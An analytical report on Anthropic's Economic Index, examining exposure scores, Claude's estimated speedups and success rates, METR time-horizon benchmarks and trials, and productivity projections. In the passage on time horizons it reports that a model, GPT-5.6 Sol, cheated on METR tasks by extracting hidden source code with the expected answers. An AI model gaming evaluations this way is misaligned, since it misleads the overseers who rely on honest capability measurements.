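| Claude.ai, February 2026 | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| Claude API, February 2026 | −0.15 | −0.06 |
| Copilot | −0.19 | −0.16 |
| Copilot, reweighted | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Combined score from Claude | −0.14 | 0.00 |
| Combined score from Claude, reweighted | −0.01 | −0.02 |

Yin and Ogut report that, across the eight scores they had not reweighted, the largest estimate (−0.22) is 1.9 times the smallest (−0.12). A researcher using the first Claude release would thus find about half the employment decline found with the February 2026 release, given the same workers and method.

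The estimates are poor evidence about AI's effect on employment. For six of the scores, employment in the more exposed occupations already had a different trend before 2023. Leaving out the two pandemic years also removes several of the declines. Yin and Ogut treat the analysis mainly as a test of the scores, and the instability of the results supports their warning.

### Claude's consumer and business channels

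Yin and Ogut also built the combined score separately from Claude.ai and API data. In August 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, the Claude.ai version gave a decline in employment of 0.08 to 0.10 percentage points, while the API version gave an increase of 0.02 to 0.06 points. Both channels run on Claude and use the same classifier, so Yin and Ogut attribute the opposite signs to the channels' different customers.

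This result is not very robust. None of the API increases is statistically distinguishable from zero. Without 2020 and 2021, the signs switch for August and November, and both are positive for February. The result also depends on using the combined score. When Yin and Ogut used the API's plain usage shares instead, they found declines of 0.14 and 0.15 percentage points.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of different customers either. The Claude.ai score is based on conversations and the API score on calls, so the two could differ even if the same people used both products for the same work.

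### What reweighting can and cannot fix

Yin and Ogut know ψ for each occupation, so they can divide it out, which they call reweighting to the workforce. In the example above, dividing 6.0 by 10 and 0.35 by 0.7 recovers the true values of 60% and 50%. Reweighting shrank the employment estimate by 93% for the combined Claude score, from −0.139 to −0.010, and by 42% for Copilot, from −0.191 to −0.110. Yin and Ogut expected a smaller change for Copilot because its scores are closer to the makeup of the American workforce.

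The 93% figure is imprecise. The margin of error around the reweighted Claude estimate runs from a decline of about 0.10 points to an increase of about 0.08, so a good part of the original decline could be real. Without the pandemic years, there was almost no decline even before reweighting.

Reweighting also changes which jobs look most exposed. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries are near the top of the original ranking, while the new ranking is led by customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. Those last three are very large occupations, so the reweighted score may partly reflect how many people hold a job rather than how much of it AI can do.

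The choice of ranking could affect policy. Yin and Ogut imagine a $10 billion retraining fund distributed according to Claude usage. About $3.9 billion would go to occupations with above-median wages in which more than 60% of workers have degrees. Distributing the fund according to employment instead would shift that money toward middle-wage occupations.

Dividing by ψ leaves the term η, which depends on the tasks people in each occupation bring to the platform. Suppose AI could do 50% of a clerk's whole job, but clerks use Claude only for work such as drafting emails, and AI could do 70% of that. If ψ is also 0.7, the clerks' score is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Dividing by ψ gives 70%, which is still above the true 50%. To correct this, researchers would need to know how a representative group of clerks divides its time among the same tasks. Yin and Ogut know of no data that show this.

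The remaining error may be large. The combined score's estimates varied across Anthropic's five releases, and reweighting removed only 51% of that variation for employment, 32% for wages and 15% for labor force participation. Changes in the tasks people brought to Claude, or in how the classifier labeled them, could account for the rest.

Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as bounds on the true effect, which would put the decline between 0.01 and 0.14 points. These bounds hold only if the selection of tasks within occupations biases the result in the same direction as the selection of occupations. This is plausible if early users pick both the jobs and the tasks where AI helps most, but the usage data aren't enough to confirm it.

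Another problem with ψ is that the Index counts tasks, not workers, so reweighting treats coding by students and other non-programmers as over-representation of programmers. Bick and colleagues make the related objection that broad task labels assign some people's usage to the wrong occupations.

Exposure measures disagree for reasons besides selection. Yin and Ogut also compared several of them with the government's projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. For each standard deviation increase in an occupation's combined Claude score, projected growth was 0.70 percentage points lower, or 0.38 after reweighting. With Copilot's scores, it was 1.50 points lower. But with a measure based on workers' own reports of AI use, which doesn't depend on any one platform, it was 1.67 points higher. Using AI may not be the same as being at risk from it, whatever the source of the data.

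Yin and Ogut still consider chat logs useful because they show which tasks active users bring to AI, in more detail and more often than surveys can. But logs contain nothing about people who don't use the platform or workers who have already lost tasks to AI, so Yin and Ogut consider them better evidence of how AI assists current users than of whether it replaces workers. They recommend that researchers report reweighted results next to the originals, try data from several platforms, and eventually link logs to representative surveys.

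### Anthropic's interest in the results

Anthropic sells Claude and also uses it to measure how people use the product. Evidence that people use Claude for skilled, well-paid work is good for the company's business. This matters least for each occupational group's share of usage, since the company gains little from labeling a conversation as programming rather than office work. It matters more for success rates and time savings, because Claude is in effect grading its own work and higher numbers make the product look better.

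Interpretation also leaves room for bias. Anthropic, for example, took the rising concentration of API use in the most common tasks as a sign of economic value, but usage shares don't measure value, and a task may be common simply because it is cheap to run.

The data Anthropic released with the January report cover both Claude.ai and the API and include the new measures, such as success. The Claude.ai data are also broken down by country and region. Outsiders can use the data to recalculate the shares, compare them with employment and follow them over time. Yin and Ogut's criticism of scores based on Claude usage relies on Anthropic's public releases.

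Recalculating can also expose problems in outsiders' work. Yin and Ogut put computing's share of Claude.ai conversations in the first release at 28% in their main text, but at 37%, Anthropic's published figure, in their appendix. Computing's share had grown by February 2026 if it started at 28%, but had shrunk if it started at 37%. They don't explain the difference, but others can at least look for the cause in the public data.

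The release contains totals and no conversations, so nobody outside Anthropic can reread a sample to check whether Claude assigned the right task label or completed the task. Researchers can test the method on public chats, as *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* did for tasks, but this doesn't show how accurate the method is on Claude's own traffic. Anthropic could allow a stronger check while protecting privacy by letting independent reviewers grade conversations from users who agreed to it.

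OpenAI's figures have much the same limits. OpenAI also classifies its users' work automatically, and *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) offers the results for anyone to reuse. Agreement between the two companies' figures would be weaker evidence than agreement with a survey that neither company runs. Even the survey is not completely separate, because the economist David Deming coauthored both Bick and colleagues' paper and the OpenAI data.

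## Does Claude save more time on work that needs more education?

Anthropic found that Claude saves proportionally more time on requests that take more schooling to understand. To calculate the speedup, Anthropic divided Claude's estimate of the time a professional would need alone by Claude's estimate of the time needed with Claude. Cutting an hour's work to ten minutes is a speedup of 6. On Claude.ai in November 2025, the speedup was about 9 for prompts that take 12 years of schooling to understand (high school level) and about 12 for prompts that take 16 (college level).

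Claude also failed slightly more often on more sophisticated requests. By its own assessment, it succeeded on 70% of tasks below high school level, such as answering basic questions about products, and on 66% of college-level tasks, such as developing analysis plans.

The average Claude.ai conversation involved work that would take a person 3.1 hours without Claude and took 15 minutes with it, and 67% of conversations succeeded. The average API record involved work that would take a person 1.7 hours without Claude and took 5 minutes with it, but only 49% succeeded. Speedups were higher in the API at every reading level. Anthropic suggests that this is because businesses pick tasks that suit automation and because each API record contains only one exchange.

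Dividing the average task time without Claude, 3.1 hours, by the average time with it, 15 minutes, gives a speedup of 12.4. But the average prompt on Claude.ai, which needs 12.2 years of education, should have a speedup of only about 9. Both figures can be right, because long tasks count for more in a ratio of averages. If Claude cuts one task from six hours to 24 minutes and another from 12 minutes to 6, the average times are 3.1 hours and 15 minutes, but the speedups are 15 and 2, which average 8.5.

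### Minutes saved

A speedup of 12 saves only slightly more time than a speedup of 9, because a speedup of 9 already cuts most of the time a task takes. The table applies Anthropic's figures to a task that takes one hour without Claude.

| | High school level | College level |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 9 | 12 |
| Time with Claude | 6.7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time saved | 53.3 minutes | 55 minutes |
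| Success rate | about 70% | 66% |
| Speedup × success rate | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Time saved × success rate | 37 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Speedup if the user redoes failed tasks alone | 2.4 | 2.4 |

When Claude succeeds, it saves 1.7 more minutes per hour on college-level work than on work that needs less education. Anthropic reports that complex tasks still benefit more after it excludes tasks with low success rates or multiplies each speedup by the chance of success. Multiplying the published speedups by the success rates gives the same result, but multiplying the minutes saved by those rates does not.

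The last row counts the cost of failure more directly. If Claude fails, the user has spent time on the conversation and still has to do the work:

expected time = time with Claude + (1 − success rate) × time alone

This gives 24.7 minutes for the high school task and 25.4 minutes for the college one, a speedup of about 2.4 times for both. The formula somewhat understates the speedup, since a failed conversation may still leave the user with a usable draft or a better idea of the problem.

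The 70% success rate in the high school column is an approximation, because it describes tasks that need less than a high school education. The rate for tasks that need exactly 12 years of education is probably a little lower. If it were 68%, multiplying the minutes saved by the success rate would give 36 minutes for both columns.

Anthropic's figures therefore don't show that Claude speeds up college-level work more than high-school-level work once failures are included. The speedup matters most when people have more of the same work waiting. An analyst, for example, might use the freed time to do more analyses. If the amount of work is fixed, the minutes saved matter more, and they are nearly equal for the two levels of work.

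Educated workers could still gain more if they bring Claude longer tasks. Claude estimates that software requests would take a person 3.3 hours without its help and personal requests 1.8 hours, and that both take about 15 minutes with it. Multiplying the time saved by the success rates of 61% for software and 78% for personal requests gives an average saving of about 112 minutes per software conversation and 73 minutes per personal one. But for each hour the work would take without Claude, the saving is about 34 minutes for software and 40 minutes for personal requests.

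Anthropic also found that the share of automated use was about the same at every reading level, on Claude.ai and in the API. If people had delegated sophisticated work more readily, that might have suggested that white-collar jobs are more exposed to automation.

### Problems with the estimates

Claude's estimates of the time people spend with AI may vary too little. It estimates about 15 minutes for both software and personal requests, although it thinks the software requests would take nearly twice as long as the personal ones without AI. If other requests follow this pattern, the larger speedups on tasks that need more education mostly reflect Claude's estimates of how long people need without AI. If Claude overestimated that time by a third for college-level tasks but not for simpler ones, a ninefold speedup on the college-level tasks would appear to be twelvefold.

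Claude's time estimates could exaggerate the difference between short and long tasks even if they put the tasks in roughly the right order. Anthropic's earlier check, which found that the estimates correlate with real times on software tasks, doesn't rule this out.

The time a task would take without Claude is also based on a professional doing it, whoever the user is. Claude judged that 18% of the people making software requests could not have done the work themselves. A user who would never have written the program without Claude benefits from having it, but hasn't saved any time.

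The transcript doesn't show what happens after the chat, including the time people spend checking the answer. Checking could easily take longer for work that needs more education, since an error in an analysis plan is harder to spot than one in a product description. If checking added 5 minutes to the high-school-level task in the table and 10 minutes to the college-level one, the speedups would fall to 5.1 and 4, and the high-school-level task would have the larger speedup.

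Users also probably avoid giving Claude tasks they expect it to fail at. A lawyer may use it to summarize a contract but not to plan a trial. The 12-fold speedup therefore applies to the college-level tasks that people thought were worth trying, and the rest of their work may gain much less.

### Success on longer tasks

Claude's success rate fell as tasks got longer. In API use, it was around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour and roughly 45% for those that would take five hours or more. Anthropic fitted a straight line to the data, and the line reaches 50% at 3.5 hours.

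On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly as tasks got longer that Anthropic had to extrapolate, and it estimated that success would reach 50% at about 19 hours. That is a drop of only about one percentage point per extra hour from 67% at 3.1 hours. Anthropic attributes the slow decline to users breaking long tasks into steps and correcting Claude along the way.

The 3.5-hour figure depends on Anthropic's choice to fit the line to averages for O*NET tasks rather than to individual records. Records averaged 1.7 hours of work and 49% of them succeeded, a lower rate than the line gives for that length. Common API tasks must therefore fail more often than rare ones of similar length. A line fitted to individual records would probably reach 50% at under two hours.

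Anthropic compares these results with a benchmark from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task on which it should succeed half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the model takes. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as:

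success probability = 1 / (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. That probability is 50% when *t* equals *h*.

METR put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the January data, at about 2 hours, well below Anthropic's 19 hours for Claude.ai. But the two numbers measure different things. METR gives every model the same tasks and has it work on them alone, whereas Claude's users pick the tasks and can step in when something goes wrong. METR scores results automatically and mostly measures how long people take, while Anthropic relies on Claude to judge the results and estimate the times. METR's tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

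Some of the differences make METR's tasks easier than real work. The tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. The human experts also start with little background, so a task that takes them two hours may take less time for an employee who already knows the project.

### Newer models

The success rates of 67% and 49% describe models from November 2025. METR's horizons have grown several times over since then:

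| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | – |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is so wide because the benchmark had too few tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. Estimates for recent models are also noisier because METR more often had to guess how long the longest tasks take people. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

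A model's measured time horizon also depends on how cheating is scored. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Claude might miss similar problems when it grades conversations for the Index.

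*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news article that credits The Information. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for the horizon, compared with the seven months METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025.

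The trend in time horizons is more certain than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

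Progress has also been slower on work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much college-level work depends on such judgment, so the success rate on that work may not have risen as fast as the time horizons suggest.

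Company data suggest the same. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with the task horizons that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Even so, newer models would very likely succeed on more of the tasks that people brought to Claude in November 2025. That could make the speedup larger again for work that needs more education. If success rose to 90% at both levels in the one-hour example, and users still redid the failed tasks themselves, the speedup would be 4.7 for high-school-level work and 5.5 for college-level work.

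The average success rate on Claude.ai might not rise as much, because people may respond to a better model by giving it harder problems. Changes in who uses Claude also affect the averages. Anthropic found that by February 2026, after the release of Opus 4.5, the average estimated time a person would need to do the task alone had fallen by about two minutes, as casual users brought simpler requests.

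### Experiments with programmers

In a controlled experiment, researchers can time the same kind of work with and without AI, so they don't need a model's estimate of the time saved. METR's experiments with programmers can test whether the savings are as large as Anthropic estimates, but not whether they are larger for work that needs more education.

METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, allowing AI on some tasks and not on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. In Anthropic's terms, that is a speedup of 0.84. The developers also misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

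METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* quotes METR's separate results for two groups. Developers from the original trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.2 times, while newly recruited developers took 4% less time. Both confidence intervals include zero, and they extend to a 38% reduction for the returning developers and a 15% reduction for the new ones.

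METR considers these results unreliable. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speedup too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so it was hard to tell how much time they had spent on any one task.

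These biases could hide a substantial speedup, but 1.2 is far below 9 or 12. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study counts as a task. METR timed whole pieces of work, including reading code, testing and revising. Suppose a repair takes two hours, and only 30 minutes is spent writing code. If Claude makes the writing ten times as fast, the repair still takes 93 minutes, a speedup of 1.3. Anthropic might record only the conversation about the code and report a speedup of 10.

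METR's participants were also working on software they knew well, where an expert needs less help. A Claude.ai user may be working with an unfamiliar language or library, and can choose to ask only when help seems worthwhile.

People's own estimates fall between the experiments and Anthropic's figures. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR doubts that the gains are this large. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured productivity, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

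Newer models seem to save more time than older ones. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot didn't measure how much time either model saves in total. But both models are newer than those in Anthropic's January data, which suggests programmers could save more time now than they did then.

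### Evidence from software companies

Company records can show whether faster coding leads to more finished software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of about 300 million work events at 718 companies, from January 2021 to March 2026. They compared companies that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. The comparison shows the tools' effect only if the companies would have changed in similar ways without them. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because security and legal approval take much longer at some firms than at others.

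| Measure | After adopting AI assistants | After adopting AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Saved changes to code | +9% | +20% |
| Code submissions for review | +5% | +23% |

Only the increase in saved changes was statistically significant for assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types or answer questions in a chat. All three increases were significant for agents, which can carry out longer tasks partly on their own.

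These are averages for whole companies, including engineers who rarely used the tools. If only half of a company's engineers used agents, a 30% increase overall would mean an increase of about 60% among those who did. That is still far below the ninefold or twelvefold gains in Anthropic's estimates, although lines of code and time per task are different measures.

The companies didn't finish significantly more software. Chen and Stratton counted completed work items and projects, and the results for agents rule out an increase in output of more than 12%. They also found no sign that companies were completing bigger items.

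The extra code got held up in review, where other engineers check it before the company uses it. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the code needed revision. Anthropic's speedups leave out this kind of work, because the time a colleague spends checking Claude's code doesn't appear in the conversation that produced it.

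## How much of a job, and of the economy, do the savings reach?

Companies in Chen and Stratton's study wrote more code with AI but finished little extra software, partly because other engineers still had to review the code. Most jobs have a similar limit. When Claude speeds up one task, the worker still has to do the others, so the total saving depends on how much of the day that task takes up. In January 2026 Anthropic estimated how much of the workday Claude could handle in each occupation, and how much faster American productivity might grow as a result.

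### Effective AI coverage

Task coverage counts all of an occupation's tasks equally, whether they fill most of the week or a few minutes of it. Effective AI coverage also accounts for working time and for Claude's success rate:

effective AI coverage = sum over tasks of (success rate × share of working time)

A task that doesn't appear in Claude.ai usage adds nothing. To calculate the time shares, Anthropic starts with Claude's estimates of the hours workers spend on each task, then adjusts them for how often workers in O*NET surveys report doing it. If Claude estimated weekly hours, as in the company's earlier work, the estimates already reflect how often workers do each task, so the adjustment may give frequent tasks too much weight.

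Imagine a records clerk with four tasks:

| Task | Share of time | In Claude usage? | Success rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data | 60% | Yes | 80% | 48% |
| Drafting letters | 10% | Yes | 70% | 7% |
| Serving visitors | 20% | No | – | 0% |
| Filing paper records | 10% | No | – | 0% |

The clerk's task coverage is 50%, and effective AI coverage is 55%. If entering data took 20% of the time and serving visitors took 60%, task coverage would still be 50%, but effective AI coverage would fall to 23%.

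Data entry keyers have some of the highest effective coverage of any occupation, although only two of their nine tasks appear in Claude usage. One of the two, reading and entering data from source documents, takes up more of their time than any other task, and Claude has a high success rate on it. For the same reason, radiologists and medical transcriptionists rank higher on effective coverage than on the share of their tasks that appear. Claude has high success rates on radiologists' two main tasks, interpreting images and writing reports on them. Microbiologists rank lower on effective coverage because, although half of their tasks appear in the data, their most time-consuming work is hands-on research with laboratory equipment.

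Anthropic also lists software developers and teachers as less affected than their task coverage suggests. This compares each occupation's effective coverage with its own task coverage, so it doesn't mean that developers rank low among occupations. If all of an occupation's tasks appear in the data, its effective coverage will be lower than its task coverage unless Claude always succeeds. At the 61% success rate for software requests, a developer with complete task coverage would have effective coverage of about 61%. Database architects, another computing occupation, are among Anthropic's examples of jobs in which Claude can do a large part of the work. The measure also uses only Claude.ai data, so it leaves out Claude Code.

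High coverage doesn't mean Claude does these tasks on the job. A patient who asks Claude to explain a scan could add to radiologists' coverage. In Anthropic's example, a conversation matched to a teacher's lecture may not shorten any actual lecture.

Effective coverage also leaves out how much time Claude saves. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimated an average time saving of 80%, but only 20% for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly. Claude might therefore be able to do much of a radiologist's work without saving the radiologist much time.

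### From single tasks to national productivity

That 2025 paper also introduced Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics about how small improvements add up. In a competitive economy, making one activity more productive raises total output roughly in proportion to the activity's share of the economy. Anthropic applies this to labor:

gain in labor productivity = sum over tasks of (occupation's share of all wages × task's share of the occupation's time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

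The natural logarithm, ln, turns speedups into quantities that can be added. Suppose teachers earn 3% of all wages, spend 10% of their time planning lessons, and plan five times as fast with Claude. Since ln 5 is about 1.61, the productivity gain is 0.03 × 0.10 × 1.61, or about 0.5%. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.05 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

Adding up the savings across all the tasks gave an extra 1.8 percentage points of growth in output per hour each year for ten years. By the end of the decade, workers would produce about a fifth more per hour than without AI. If every task sped up fivefold, the tasks would have to make up about 11% of the country's working time, weighted by pay, to produce that gain.

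Anthropic assumed that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years and that neither the models nor people's skill with them would improve. The company describes the result as an exploration of what current usage implies, not a forecast. American labor productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1947 and 1.8% since 2019, so the estimated gain would double the recent rate.

Software developers account for 19% of the estimated gain, followed by general and operations managers at about 6%. Marketing specialists and market research analysts add 5%, customer service staff 4% and high school teachers 3%. Restaurants, construction and retail contribute little, mostly because few of their tasks appear in the data.

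Once a task has enough conversations to enter the calculation, its weight depends on wages and working time, not on its share of Claude usage. A task with 60,000 conversations counts no more than one with a few hundred if the same workers spend the same time on both. Programming's large share of usage therefore doesn't directly explain developers' large contribution.

In January, Anthropic repeated the calculation with API data and again got 1.8 points. API usage covers fewer tasks, which lowers the estimate, but its speedups are larger, and the two effects nearly cancel out.

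### Failed tasks

The 1.8-point estimate assumes that Claude always succeeds at the task. When Anthropic multiplied each task's logarithmic time saving by its success rate, the estimate fell to 1.2 points for Claude.ai and 1.0 for the API. Even an extra 1.0 point would return productivity growth to the rates of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

This adjustment is generous because it assumes that failed attempts take none of the worker's time. Anthropic justifies it by supposing that a task has several parts and that workers use Claude only for the parts it does well. If they instead try Claude on the whole task and redo it themselves when it fails, a fivefold speedup with a 67% success rate shrinks to a 1.9-fold speedup. The 1.8-point estimate would then fall to about 0.7 points instead of 1.2.

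The 1.8-point figure also depends on Claude's time estimates. In Anthropic's test on 1,000 software tasks, Claude tended to overestimate how long the work took people, which would inflate the speedups. In METR's second experiment, the returning developers worked only about 1.2 times as fast with AI. If that were the true speedup on every task, the 1.8 points would shrink to 0.2. METR's figure is probably too low, but the calculation shows how much the result depends on speedups that nobody has measured on the job.

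### The 200-conversation threshold

Anthropic's choice of which tasks to include matters even more. The 2025 paper used 100,000 conversations, and the privacy minimum of 15 conversations per task was 0.015% of that sample. In the January sample of one million, the same minimum allows tasks that are a tenth as common. Anthropic therefore counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, or 0.02% of the sample.

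Anthropic chose the threshold of 200 conversations because it reproduced the original 1.8 points, so the match on Claude.ai doesn't independently support the earlier figure. If Anthropic had included every task with at least 15 conversations, the estimate would have been about 5 points a year, enough to raise output per hour by more than 60% over a decade.

Fifteen conversations in a million are weak evidence that every worker who does a task could do it several times faster, and 200 aren't strong evidence either. A strict threshold can also leave out the main work of a small occupation because few people do it. The estimate grows with the sample even if people use Claude in the same way, so it partly measures how many tasks Anthropic has observed.

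### Bottleneck tasks

A teacher who plans lessons faster still spends the same time in the classroom. To allow for such bottlenecks, Anthropic replaced the simple sum within each occupation with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula:

job speedup = (w₁s₁^ρ + w₂s₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Each w is a task's share of working time, and each s is its speedup, which is 1 if AI doesn't help. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra output from one task can make up for missing output from another. If σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and those with the smallest speedups limit the gain for the whole job. If σ is above 1, the tasks are substitutes, and a worker can make more use of those with the largest speedups. If σ is 1, the formula becomes s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ and so on, which gives the same result as the original calculation.

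The table applies the formula to a job in which AI speeds up half the work tenfold and leaves the other half unchanged. The last column shows a job in which AI speeds up all the work by 3.2 times.

| Elasticity σ | Calculation for the first job | Half the work 10 times as fast | All the work 3.2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 10^0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
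| 1.5 | (0.5 × 10^(1/3) + 0.5)³ | 3.9 | 3.2 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the first job could at most double in speed, even if AI did half of the work instantly. When AI speeds up every task equally, no task becomes a bottleneck, so the elasticity makes no difference. If AI speeds up only a few tasks, the overall gain is smaller when tasks are complements and larger when they are substitutes.

The elasticity also matters little when speedups are small. If AI made half of the job only 10% faster, the whole job would speed up by about 5% at all three elasticities. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and the speedups in Anthropic's report are large.

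For the whole economy, Anthropic got these results, in percentage points of extra productivity growth a year:

| Elasticity | Claude.ai | API | Claude.ai, adjusted for success | API, adjusted for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | – | – |

API estimates change more with the elasticity because API usage is concentrated in fewer tasks and occupations. Adjusting for success makes less difference at an elasticity of 0.5 than at 1, because if unassisted work already limits a job's output, it matters less whether Claude makes the other tasks ten times as fast or five times.

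Anthropic's formula keeps workers' hours on each task fixed. If workers could divide their time in the most productive way, the first job in the example would speed up by 2.3 times at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 4.3 times at 1.5. In that respect, the estimates at both elasticities are probably too low. But the formula accounts for bottlenecks only within occupations. The gain to the economy would be smaller if, for example, faster programmers couldn't finish a product until lawyers approved it.

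In January, Anthropic didn't say which elasticity was most likely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a later working paper from the Anthropic Institute (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), uses 0.5, which would favor the lower estimates of 0.6 to 0.9 points. But that value comes from a study of how easily three broad groups of occupations can replace one another, which is weak evidence about the tasks within a single job. Other estimates of the elasticity range from below 1 to above 1.

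There is reason to expect the tasks within a job to be complements, meaning that each is worth less if another is done badly. In an example from aleximas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a cook has to follow the whole recipe, because extra care with the sauce won't make up for raw chicken.

The order of tasks may also affect the savings. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighboring steps as a chain. Suppose AI can do five of a job's ten steps. If the five are consecutive, a person hands the work over once and takes it back once, but if they alternate with human steps, the work changes hands after nearly every step. It can be worth giving AI a step that a person does better, if that step would otherwise break the chain. Demirer and colleagues found that AI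 more often carries out a step when it also carries out the neighboring ones. Neither effective coverage nor the CES formula accounts for the order of tasks, so two jobs with identical scores could gain very different amounts.

### Can bottlenecks raise pay?

A bottleneck limits the gain in productivity, but it may benefit the worker who handles it. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a job in which the quality of the final product is found by multiplying together the quality of every task, so one bad task spoils the whole product. The worker has a fixed amount of time and can put more of it into the remaining tasks when a machine takes one over.

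A home inspector might spend half the day examining a house and half writing the report. If the quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and the quality of the whole job comes from multiplying the two, the job's quality is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If AI writes the report at a quality of 0.4, the inspector can spend the whole day on the house and raise that task's quality to 1. The job's quality then rises to 0.4, even though the AI's report is worse than the inspector's would have been.

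Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise because better work on the remaining task is now worth more. They conclude that when tasks are complements, exposure scores that add up tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace. Effective AI coverage is a sum of this kind, so a score of 55% doesn't mean that an employer could do without 55% of its clerks.

The gain may not last if AI keeps taking over tasks. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), better data make machines more productive, which raises the value of labor, but automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their wages. When tasks are complements, the two effects eventually cancel out and wages stop growing, but when tasks are easier to substitute, automation can stop spreading and wages keep growing. Gans and Goldfarb's result is about jobs that AI has only partly automated, so both models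 can be right at different stages of automation.

Bottlenecks can also shift pay from one occupation to another. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, pay in office, sales, professional and management jobs is 11.5% lower in 2030 than it would be without AI. In all other occupations, which AI doesn't affect directly in their model, pay is 34% higher because the economy needs more of the work AI can't do, such as construction and electrical work. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could reduce that advantage.

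### Other estimates from 2026

Other estimates of AI's effect on the economy vary even more than Anthropic's. The yearly figures below are rough conversions that spread each gain evenly over the period.

| Estimate | Published result | Rough yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Economics, central case | US productivity about 3.5% higher over a decade | 0.3 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest scenario | GDP 1.6% higher by 2030 | 0.4 points |
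| Korinek and colleagues, substantial scenario | GDP 8.3% higher by 2030 | 2 points |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | GDP 32% higher by 2030 | 7 points |

The first row comes from *The economic impact of AI*, in which the consultancy Oxford Economics describes four possible paths. Its central case is about half of Anthropic's lowest figure. The other rows measure total output instead of output per hour, and nearly all of their gains come after 2027. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios. Some of them work for Anthropic, and one, Peter McCrory, also coauthored the January report, so their paper isn't an independent check on the Index.

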